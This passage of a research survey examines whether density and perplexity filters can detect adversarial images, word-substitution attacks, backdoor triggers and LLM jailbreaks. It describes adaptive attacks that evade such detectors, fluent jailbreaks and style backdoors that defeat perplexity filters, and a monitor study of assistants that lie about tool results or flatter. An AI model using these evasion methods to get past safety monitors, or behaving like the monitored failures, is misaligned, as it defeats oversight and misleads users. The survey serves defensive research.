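| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

Testing only λ = 2 would have suggested that at least two thirds of adaptive attacks fail, but with a better weight, the attack succeeded on 86–99% of inputs. Resistance to unaware attackers was also a poor guide to resistance to adaptive ones. Swin-T had the lowest failure rate of the four when the attacker ignored the detector and the highest when the attacker accounted for it.

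### Adversarial inputs for the density model itself

Density models also have adversarial inputs. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) attacked the likelihood directly, without a classifier, in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*.

They began with a Gaussian, for which the best attack has an exact solution. The log-density at $x$ is

$$C - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top K^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where μ is the mean, $K$ is the covariance matrix and $C$ is a constant. Starting from the mean, a shift of length $r$ in a direction with variance $v$ lowers the log-density by $r^2/2v$. The most damaging direction is therefore the one in which the data vary least. A shift of 0.1 costs only 0.005 nats (units of natural logarithm) in a direction with standard deviation 1, but 50 nats in a direction with standard deviation 0.01.

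This may explain why attacks that ignore the detector tend to produce images that look so improbable. These attacks change thousands of pixel values without regard to how natural images vary, so part of the change falls in directions where natural images hardly vary. The border pixels of MNIST are an extreme example. An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid those directions and still have many others to use.

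Pope and colleagues then attacked Glow, a normalizing flow, using projected gradient descent to make natural CIFAR-10 images look as improbable as possible. The table shows the average bits per dimension for the standard model and for one they trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Largest change per pixel value (ε) | Standard Glow | Glow trained on clean and attacked images |
|---|---|---|
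| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 |

A model that treated all pixel values as equally likely would score 8 bits per dimension. Standard Glow does worse than that on images attacked at ε = 2, even though they look unchanged to a person. Random noise raises the score much less than the attack does. On photographs of faces, with ε = 8, noise raised the score of another flow, RealNVP, from 2.9 to 5.8, while 50 steps of the attack raised it to 24.9. Anyone who can slightly alter legitimate images could use such an attack to get them rejected.

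The opposite attack matters more for evasion. Pope and colleagues started from random static and changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels to raise the image's likelihood. One such image reached 4.2 bits per dimension, not far from the average photograph's 3.4, although a person would still see only static. This counts against premise 2, because almost no natural photograph looks like static.

Training on attacked images made the likelihood far more stable, with little loss on clean images. It's less clear that this would help a detector, because it trains the model to assign high likelihood to slightly altered photographs, including those altered to fool a classifier. The scores in the table are all for attacks that lower the likelihood, whereas an attacker evading a detector needs to raise it.

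### Retraining the detector

A defender could collect images that evade the detector and train it to reject them. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tested this idea on a detector that uses logits and does not estimate density. The detector is a small neural network that takes the ten logits for each CIFAR-10 image and their averages over noisy copies of the image, 20 numbers in total. It builds on the noise test that Tramèr and colleagues later broke.

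Hosseini and colleagues first made adversarial images whose logits resembled those of natural images, and nearly all of these got past the detector. After they retrained the detector on such images, it caught 62.7% of new ones at a 5% false positive rate. They then ran an attack that included the retrained detector in its objective, and detection fell to 1.7%.

Next they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and training it on the resulting images. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original kind of evading image, but it caught only 2.9% of images made to evade it, a lower rate than the 5% of legitimate images it rejected.

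Hosseini and colleagues' experiment shows that a detector can learn to catch one set of evading images without getting any better at catching the next. It is too narrow to prove their broader conclusion that no detector can rely on the statistics of logits, because each round used only 1,000 adversarial images and the classifier never changed. It is even weaker evidence about density models, which can use far more than 20 numbers per image.

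*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) builds the cycle of attack and defence into training. The attacker chooses the image that maximises the detector's error, and the defender adjusts the detector to reduce that error. No known method finds this image exactly, so the paper approximates it with gradient attacks such as projected gradient descent. The detector therefore learns only from the evading images that those attacks find.

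Retraining the features as well as the detector gives better results. Joe and colleagues trained a network to place clean images in one Gaussian cluster per class and successful adaptive attacks in a separate cluster. The detector rejects an image whose features lie too far from the nearest clean cluster, so it still works by density, but training it requires attacks. The table shows how often an adaptive attack succeeded against it on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could aim for any wrong label, at a 1% false positive rate. For comparison, the table includes classifiers that reject images on which they are unsure. Madry and TRADES are called "adversarially trained" because their training included adversarial images.

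| Defence | Attack success, ε ≈ 8 | Attack success, ε ≈ 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis detector | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary classifier, rejecting when unsure | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained classifier (Madry), rejecting when unsure | 44% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained classifier (TRADES), rejecting when unsure | 40% | 82% |
| Joe and colleagues' retrained clusters | 40% | 61% |

At ε ≈ 8, the size of change used in training, the clusters did no better than the best adversarially trained classifier, which suggests that most of the protection comes from training on attacks. The clusters did help against larger changes. Their worst result was 72%, against an attack limited instead by the total change across all pixel values.

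These success rates are lower bounds, since a better attack could raise them. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences. The original papers had already tested nearly all of them against some form of adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy using only well-known attack techniques.

### Attackers without full access

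Most of these attackers had the detector's weights, which real attackers may lack. Joe and colleagues call such complete access unrealistic but use it because it tests the defence more thoroughly. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, an attacker without the weights still knows which defence is in place, so only experiments can show how much hiding the weights helps.

Hiding the kernel density detector from the attacker did not make it any harder to evade on digit images. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training data and the attacker the remaining 5%. The attacker knew the classifier but had to build a substitute density estimate from that small share. Images that evaded the substitute also evaded the real detector, with no increase in distortion. This is unsurprising, because the full-access attack had itself used only 100 training images, and anyone with similar data can make a similar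 density estimate.

Images that evade one score can also evade others. *TriScore* reports that images made to evade its detector also got past five standard scores at least 99% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate. The five include the energy score on its own, and the attack had not targeted any of them separately.

However, Tramèr and colleagues warn that attacks made on a substitute model are often weak. Even the best typically succeed less than half the time unless the substitute closely resembles the real model, and two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside. Uesato and colleagues gave their attacker the actual PixelCNN, so their 0% doesn't show how well an attacker would do with a PixelCNN they had trained themselves. Such an attacker could at least aim for a likelihood well above the cut-off, as the joint attack did, to allow for differences between the models.

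An attacker who can query the system can estimate the gradients instead of using a substitute, as Uesato and colleagues did where ordinary gradients were unavailable. This takes many more evaluations of the model, so query limits would make it harder.

### Image detectors in 2026

Recent detectors remain vulnerable to joint attacks. *TriScore* states that its detector is not robust to an attacker who knows about it and is unlikely to be more robust than the scores it is built from. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier diffusion-based detector as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that also use diffusion models.

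Detectors of AI-generated images have a similar weakness. Some compare an image with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it, on the theory that the model reproduces generated images more faithfully than real ones. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacked three of these detectors, training each on images from four different generators. With ε = 8 and 100 steps of projected gradient descent, accuracy fell to nearly 0% in every case. Attacks on these detectors and on detectors of adversarial inputs both exploit the fact that a generative model's score changes smoothly with the pixels.

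Zhou and colleagues instead test whether the features of a batch of incoming images are spread differently from those of a clean reference set. A batch gives more evidence than one image, and an attacker who sends many adversarial images has to make them look normal as a group. An earlier test of this kind detected 91% of batches of 100 adversarial images but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues' test caught almost all batches of 10 at ε = 4, and they report that it also withstood an adaptive attack they designed.

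Their experiments include mixed batches in which as few as 20% of the images are adversarial. An attacker who needs only one mistake could send one adversarial image among nine legitimate ones, or 10%. Even when the test raises an alarm, it flags the whole batch, so the defender still has to work out which image caused it.

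## Perplexity and density filters for text

The joint attack on images changes every pixel value a little at each step. This doesn't work on text, because there is nothing halfway between "sweet" and another word. People also notice a wrong word more easily than a pixel value that is off by 3%. Both facts should help the defender, and they do against some attacks.

### Rare words in altered reviews

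A common attack on a text classifier replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews labelled positive or negative. The classifier was 99.9% confident that "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" was positive. After an attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", it labelled the review negative.

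Mozes and colleagues found that all four attacks they studied tended to replace words with much rarer ones. In one attack on IMDb film reviews, the substitutes were typically about a twelfth as common in the training data as the words they replaced. This fits the argument for density defences, since classifiers are trained on few examples of rare words.

Their detector counts words instead of using a full density model. It replaces each rare word with its most common near-synonym and runs the classifier again. If confidence in the original label drops by more than a set amount, the detector rejects the text. In the example, it put back "smart" and "sweet", and the classifier returned to 99.9% positive. On IMDb, it caught 76–92% of successful attacks with a false positive rate of about 9%. On SST-2, it caught 57–75% with a false positive rate of about 11%. The substitution also raised the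 classifier's accuracy from 41% to 75% against the most damaging attack on IMDb.

Mozes and colleagues also restricted the attacks to substitutes as common as the original words. The attacks then succeeded much less often because they had fewer words to choose from. This preliminary experiment left open whether the detector would catch the attacks that still worked, but it shows that making adversarial text look normal can make an attack less likely to succeed. The joint attack on the PixelCNN, by contrast, succeeded without exceeding the usual limit on pixel changes.

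### Density in a text classifier's features

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, fitted Gaussians to the features of text classifiers built from the language models BERT and RoBERTa, much as Lee and colleagues had done for images. The usual way of fitting a Gaussian works poorly here. The last layer has 768 features, and in some directions their variance is only about $10^{-12}$ (a standard deviation of one millionth), so the Mahalanobis distance treats a shift of a few millionths in such a direction as a serious anomaly. A few odd training texts can also distort the estimated mean and covariance.

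Their method, robust density estimation, deals with these problems in turn. It first compresses the 768 features into 100 that capture most of the variation. It then searches for the most tightly packed subset of the training texts, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and fits the Gaussian to that subset alone. By default, the subset contains slightly more than half of the texts. The method needs no examples of attacks.

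The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught at a 10% false positive rate. The ranges cover both classifiers and up to four word-substitution attacks.

| Detector | IMDb (median 161 words) | AG-News (median 44 words) | SST-2 (median 16 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 25–49% | 31–77% | 20–35% |
| Word frequency | 62–92% | 53–91% | 35–81% |
| Gaussian, fitted the usual way | 76–88% | 65–83% | 23–44% |
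| Robust density estimation | 88–99% | 85–98% | 48–74% |

GPT-2 is the only full language model in the table, yet its perplexity was usually the weakest signal. The AG-News results suggest that this is because an attacker who uses a language model to choose words avoids much of the detection without trying to. Perplexity detected 71–77% of the attacks that simply looked for effective synonyms, but only 31–37% of those from two subtler attacks, one of which used BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence. Neither of these two attacks was designed to evade a perplexity filter.

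Robust density estimation kept working on the subtler attacks because it uses the classifier's features. A word-substitution attack normally stops as soon as the label changes. This leaves the text near the boundary between two classes, where few ordinary texts lie. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep changing words until the features look more like those of the wrong class. Yoo and colleagues tried this on IMDb, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.95–0.99 to 0.92–0.95. They recovered part of the loss by adjusting the classifier with 80 ordinary adversarial texts.

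That attacker did not have the model's parameters. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to them could easily evade the detector by targeting its likelihood score. They approximated such an attack, and it evaded the detector, but the resulting texts had more grammatical errors, had higher perplexity and strayed further from the original meaning. They argue that people or other filters would notice these texts. This is a reasonable case for using two detectors that measure different things, but they did not test an attacker who targeted both.

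### Attacks that aim for fluency

Some attacks add the same few words, called a universal trigger, to every input. Early triggers were gibberish such as "zoning tapping fiennes". Those three words appear in the training data 14 times on average, compared with 6,700 times for the words in ordinary reviews, so a simple check of word frequency would expose them.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) searched for triggers among the outputs of a text generator, which already resembled English. They then ranked the candidates by how much they harmed the classifier's performance and how probable they were under GPT-2. Putting "combined energy efficiency" in front of negative film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them to 20%. The best eight-word trigger reduced it from 82.6% to 8.6%. Gibberish of the same length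 reduced it to 2.9%, so in this case making the trigger fluent weakened the attack only slightly.

On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-2 assigned the triggers a higher probability on average than the real sentences. A perplexity filter strict enough to reject most of these triggers would also reject many real sentences. Human raters were better at telling the two apart. In a survey covering both tasks, they judged 44% of the attack texts natural, against 83% of real texts and 23% of texts with gibberish triggers.

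Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found a way to use gradients despite the gaps between words. Their attack gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities can change smoothly, so gradient descent works on them, and the attack draws actual tokens from them at the end. It minimises

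$$\ell + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho,$$

where $\ell$ is a margin like $J$, NLL is the text's negative log-likelihood under a language model, and $\rho$ measures how far the meaning has moved from the original. The first two terms are the joint objective that Uesato and colleagues used on images.

The attack reduced accuracy to below 10% in almost every test. On AG-News, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5%, while an earlier attack that swapped words by trial and error had lowered it only to 10.6%. The fluency term visibly improved the text. In a news story about Turkey and the European Union, the attack produced non-words such as "accessrage" without the term, but the odd yet readable "eurozone Union" with it. Guo and colleagues report no perplexities, so it isn't clear how many of their texts a filter would have caught.

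Their accuracy figures may also slightly overstate the attack's effect. In one example, the attack changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the classifier's output changed from "contradiction" to "entailment", which is arguably correct. Guo and colleagues point out that inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a small edit does not necessarily preserve it. An attacker has to cause an error while keeping the text fluent and preserving its meaning, which leaves fewer words to choose from.

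However, attackers can still produce fluent triggers. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, added perplexity to the attacker's objective and restricted which parts of speech the trigger could use. Their triggers still reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy to as little as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones.

### Removing backdoor triggers with ONION

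A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants during training. The attacker slips altered examples into the training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as the meaningless token "cf". Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed finding the trigger through perplexity. As *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes the method, it deletes each word in turn and computes

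$$s_i = \text{perplexity}(x) - \text{perplexity}(x \text{ without word } i)$$

using GPT-2. If deleting a word makes the rest of the text much more predictable, that word is probably out of place, and ONION removes it before the classifier sees the text.

This should work better on short texts than on long ones. Suppose that the ordinary tokens in a text have an average surprisal of 4 nats and the trigger has a surprisal of 12, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 160,000. In a 16-token text, deleting the trigger lowers the perplexity from 90 to 55. In a 161-token text, the same deletion lowers it only from 57 to 55, a drop that many harmless words could also cause if deleted.

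Published results on long reviews conflict. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not stop inserted triggers on IMDb. *SynGhost* (2024) reports that ONION removed almost all rare-word triggers there, but that sentence-structure triggers still worked at least 75% of the time. The dilution in the calculation above could explain the first result, and a very rare trigger or a stricter threshold could explain the second. ONION is also slow on long texts because it runs GPT-2 once for every word. In the 2023 experiments, it averaged about 1.5 seconds per text.

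In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger instead of a word. The altered training examples are paraphrases that share an uncommon grammatical pattern, and every word in them fits its context. Deleting any one word leaves the pattern mostly intact and doesn't make the text much more predictable. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) concludes that changes in perplexity no longer reveal such triggers.

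Writing style can also be a trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry, works more than 90% of the time and strongly resists ONION. Even an ordinary instruction can be a trigger. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that neither ONION nor three other defences consistently removed such a backdoor.

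Sentence structures and styles used as triggers may still be somewhat improbable, since the attacker needs a pattern that rarely occurs by chance. But the improbability is spread over the whole text, while ONION checks for it in individual words. A filter could score the whole text instead, but it would then have to distinguish a planted Biblical style from a real Bible quotation.

### Nonsense strings in chatbot prompts

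Interest in perplexity filters grew after researchers found that a computer search could produce short strings that made chatbots comply with harmful requests when added to the prompt. The strings looked like random fragments of words, code and punctuation. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) found that nearly 90% of such strings had a perplexity above 1,000. A perplexity threshold alone also rejected legitimate prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas added a small classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length. They acknowledged that their method fails on human-written jailbreaks.

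Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested filters that measure perplexity over the whole prompt or over short windows. The windowed filter can catch a short burst of nonsense that a long, ordinary request would otherwise hide. Both filters detected the optimised strings, but they also rejected some legitimate prompts.

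Jain and colleagues then let the attacker take the filter into account. With the search methods available at the time, the attacker had difficulty finding strings that had low perplexity and still worked as jailbreaks. This was a notable exception to the pattern on images. Their result may differ from that of Guo and colleagues, also on text, because the tasks were different. Guo and colleagues only had to change which of a few labels a classifier chose, whereas a jailbreak has to change how a chatbot responds to a request it would normally refuse.

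However, the difficulty was in searching for fluent jailbreaks, and Jain and colleagues did not claim that such jailbreaks were rare. They left open whether better search methods would remove this difficulty. People could already write fluent jailbreaks by hand.

### Fluent jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreak prompts that relied on framing, such as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. Most of the prompts came from more than 40 public sources. The researchers ran them on six models with downloadable weights and scored every combination of prompt and model at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of the records, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

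The evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests. There were only 100 different prompts, and if they were a random sample of such jailbreaks, a filter that caught none of them could still have a true detection rate of up to about 3%. Pratap and colleagues also define this type of jailbreak partly by its fluency and ordinary perplexity, so a perplexity filter was bound to do badly. Two of the six models, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4, accounted for 315 of the 346 successes. With no defence present, these two had complied with 56% and 24% of the prompts respectively, while the other four had refused them all.

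The audit is still informative because the prompts were already public and nobody had adapted them to the filter. The PixelCNN detector caught nearly all image attacks by people unaware of it, whereas this filter caught none of the prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues' windowed filter did slightly better on a broader mix of jailbreaks, but still caught too few to rely on.

The filter fails because it estimates how likely people are to write a text, and a harmful request can be ordinary writing. Role-play and hypothetical questions, for example, are common in legitimate conversations. Whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning, which a single word may change while hardly affecting the text's perplexity. Fluent jailbreaks therefore contradict the first of the three premises, because the inputs that cause the mistake are not especially improbable. A better language model wouldn't fix this,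 because even a more accurate estimate would give a fluent request an ordinary probability.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help either. Pratap and colleagues report that their jailbreaks had perplexity at or below the normal range, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most legitimate prompts. They did not measure false positives for this filter, but the conclusion follows if their comparison of the scores is right.

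The same audit included a defence that deletes stretches from the end of a prompt and checks what remains. It makes an assumption similar to ONION's, that the attack sits in a removable piece of text. This assumption fails when the whole prompt carries the harmful meaning. The jailbreaks succeeded 13.2% of the time however much text the defence deleted, compared with 13.3% without a defence.

### Combining density with a safety classifier

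Density scores can still help when used alongside another detector. Many chatbots run with a guard model, a safety classifier that estimates whether a conversation is harmful. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether perplexity and Mahalanobis distance could catch failures unlike any in a guard model's training data. They trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about whether a software tool had worked.

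The density scores came from the same narrow data. For perplexity, the researchers trained a language model on the safe conversations. For Mahalanobis distance, they fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's activations on those conversations. They then added each density score, weighted, to the guard model's score. The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter guard model, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

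| Monitor | Failures caught, average of seven kinds | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

The gain for jailbreaks is large, which seems to conflict with the audit. One difference is that the guard model contributes to every score, so the density score only has to push a suspicious conversation over the threshold. Another is that "improbable" here means unlike a narrow set of safe conversations, not unlike text in general, so a role-play prompt may be common on the internet and still count as improbable. This narrower standard also makes harmless but unfamiliar conversations look suspicious, as happened with the Swahili ones.

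The benefit varied with the model. Using both density scores raised the average by 7.5 percentage points for one guard model with 32 billion parameters but by only 0.4 for another with 27 billion, which Feng and colleagues suspect they trained badly. In a different comparison, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both density scores caught 36.7% of failures on average, slightly more than the 36.0% that a model about 20 times larger caught without them. Adding the scores could therefore help a developer who lacks the computing power to run the larger model.

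Even with perplexity added, the monitor still caught only 0.1% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about a missing tool. Feng and colleagues examined the token-level scores and found that only a few tokens in these conversations were surprising, so averaging over the whole conversation hid them. Flattery was easier to catch because the extravagant praise raised the perplexity of many tokens. Nobody in these tests was trying to keep the density scores normal, so the tests measure how well the monitors handle unfamiliar failures, not how well they resist adaptive attackers.

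### Legitimate text that looks improbable

A perplexity filter needs only one pass of a language model and no examples of attacks. It remains useful against nonsensical strings produced by optimisation, and automated attacks must produce readable text to get past it. Its false positives mainly affect people whose legitimate writing is unusual.

Typing errors are a clear case. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences:

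| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The second sentence means the opposite of the first, but the harmless typing error raises the perplexity far more. A filter with a cut-off of 1,000 would reject the third sentence. In a longer message, one error would have much less effect on a filter that averages over the whole text, but it could still trigger one that uses short windows. Making a filter better at finding short bursts of nonsense therefore also makes it more sensitive to typing errors.

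How often a detector wrongly flags text in less common languages depends on its training data. The Swahili conversations in Feng and colleagues' experiment were translations of harmless English ones. The monitor flagged about 11% of them when it used perplexity and 98.4% when it used Mahalanobis distance. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data reduced its false positive rate to 7.6%, with no loss in the average share of failures caught. A developer who knows about the problem can therefore reduce it easily, but 7.6% is still well above the 1% target, and speakers of languages left out of the data would still face the original error rate.

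Computer code is harder to judge, because Feng and colleagues did not measure false positives on legitimate code. Much code is repetitive, and language models give repeated text a high likelihood. With perplexity added, their monitor flagged only 0.1% of a test set of insecure code. This suggests that the code's perplexity was not very high, although a low score from the guard model could also have kept those conversations below the threshold. Passwords, encryption keys and file checksums are more likely to cause trouble. They are random or nearly random, so no language model can predict them the first time they appear, and a filter that uses short windows can easily mistake them for an attack.

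## Whether inputs that fool a model must be improbable

Fluent jailbreaks show that text doesn't have to be improbable to fool a model, since a harmful request can be ordinary writing. Images are harder to judge because their true density is unknown, and most of the evidence concerns how far adversarial images lie from the data manifold, which is a slightly different question.

### Four ways to be unusual

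Premise 1 is about low density. Papers on adversarial inputs often treat low density as interchangeable with three other properties: being far from the data manifold, lying outside the typical set (the region that holds nearly all of a distribution's samples), and looking odd to a person. Three examples are enough to show that no two of these four properties are equivalent.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, point out that certain background pixels never vary in EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Brightening one of those pixels by a single level out of 255 produces an image with zero probability, which is therefore also outside the typical set. But the image is only a tiny distance from the manifold, and nobody could see the change.

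Density and the typical set disagree at the centre of a many-dimensional Gaussian, where the density is highest but almost no samples fall.

An image can look odd to a reader and still lie on the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues generated the FONTS dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, using a program that shifts, slants and resizes each letter at random and rotates it by up to 90 degrees. An "A" lying on its side is therefore on the manifold and exactly as probable as an upright one.

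Some authors merge these ideas on purpose. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), a paper on image generation, defines the manifold as all points whose density exceeds a threshold. Under that definition, "off the manifold" means "improbable". Experiments that measure distance need a further step before they support premise 1.

### Attacks that leave the manifold

According to the off-manifold hypothesis, adversarial inputs lie away from the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues could test this properly on FONTS because they knew the program that drew the letters. For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest image that the program could produce from the same letter and typeface. The closest image was almost always the original test image, so the attack had moved it almost at right angles to the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat surface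 through its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a random change would be nearly at right angles to the surface. EMNIST images have 784 pixels, so a 50-dimensional surface leaves 734 directions that lead off it. The part of a random change that lies in those directions would be about 97% as long as the whole change.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, estimated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They then restricted attacks to directions either along the estimated manifold or off it. Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions had to move the image only 1–3% farther than unrestricted attacks, while attacks restricted to the manifold had to move it several times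 farther.

Much of that difference comes from the number of directions available to the attack. If a classifier were equally sensitive in all $n$ directions, confining the attack to $k$ of them would multiply the distance needed by roughly $\sqrt{n/k}$. The table compares this factor with Shamir and colleagues' measurements.

| Dataset | Pixel values ($n$) | Estimated manifold dimensions ($k$) | Expected increase, $\sqrt{n/k}$ | Measured increase |
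|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 times | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 times | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 times | 5.7 times |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the confined attack did worse than this simple calculation predicts. So an unrestricted attack gains from using off-manifold directions because there are far more of them, not because the classifiers were consistently more fragile in any one of them.

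The experiment also provides little evidence about probability, because natural images were further from the estimated manifold than the attack moved them. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the autoencoder's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals by 7.88 on average, while the unrestricted attack moved an image by only about 0.30. The mean squared error in the same paper implies a reconstruction gap nearer 0.55, which is still larger than the attack's change.

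### Dents in the decision boundary

Shamir and colleagues also propose that errors lie so close to the manifold because training constrains the classifier's answers only on natural images. The decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer switches from one label to another, can therefore lie anywhere in the rest of the space.

In their account, training first moves the boundary quickly towards the manifold until it lies almost flat against it, a phase they call clinging. In the second phase, training slowly pushes shallow dents into the boundary so that it passes, for example, just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. The boundary bends mostly in off-manifold directions because this lets it curve more gently than if it wove between the two groups. As a result, a tiny step straight off the manifold takes a cat image across the boundary, into a region that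 the network labels guacamole.

This explains why the changes look like noise rather than guacamole. Images of real guacamole lie far away along the manifold, and the attack doesn't move the image towards them.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in toy problems with two or three dimensions. On CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling. Clinging would produce this pattern, but other explanations could also account for it.

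If the account is right, it gives premise 1 some support, since the easiest errors to find lie off the manifold. But it doesn't rule out errors on the manifold, because the dents can be in the wrong places.

### Measurements on current models

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same tendency in CLIP, ALBEF and similar models that connect images with text. These models turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Clean embeddings vary mostly along a few directions. Attacks push embeddings in other directions as well, so an adversarial image's embedding is further, on average, from those of randomly chosen clean images than the original's was. This result is an average, and it applies to embeddings; an image could have an unusual embedding without being an unusual image.

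Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) asked how much of image space a network confidently assigns to one class in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random static and adjusted it until the network gave at least 90% probability to a chosen class, such as cat. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class varied in only about 10.

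Results were similar for CLIP at a higher image resolution. The images that it matched strongly to a description varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, whereas real photographs varied in only about 20. A description made of random letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

Almost everything these networks confidently recognise is therefore nothing like a photograph. The exact figures partly reflect the method, because static already varies in every direction and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. But in a comparison of 18 networks, the method gave lower figures for those with higher robust accuracy, so the figures also reflect a real difference between networks.

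This supports premise 1 only as a statement about typical cases, since an attacker can search for the exceptions.

### Errors on the surface of a sphere

The clearest case against premise 1 comes from artificial data with a known density. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; often cited by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*) uses two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Data points are spread evenly over both surfaces, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on.

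They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones. It made no mistakes.

The attack on the model used projected gradient descent, but rescaled the point to its original length after each step. This kept the point on its own sphere, so its correct label and true density did not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial points are as probable as any other data and lie exactly on the data manifold.

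A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have such errors. It compares a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates with a threshold, and it is perfectly accurate only if every weight lies in a certain range. After training on a million points, most of the weights were outside that range, some too high and some too low, yet the network classified all 20 million random test points correctly. At a random point, the effects of the wrong weights nearly cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards coordinates whose weights are all too high or all too low, so their effects no longer cancel. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on 50 million points, every weight ended up in the right range and the adversarial points disappeared.

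They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this data. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and $d$ the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. Then, roughly,

$$d \leq \frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $\mu$.

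This is because a high-dimensional sphere has almost all its surface near the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Any one coordinate of a random point is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Errors are as far as possible from everything else when they all lie in a cap around one pole. A cap that covers a share $\mu$ of the sphere begins at a height of about $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, and a typical point is at a height of about zero, so the cap is never far from a typical point.

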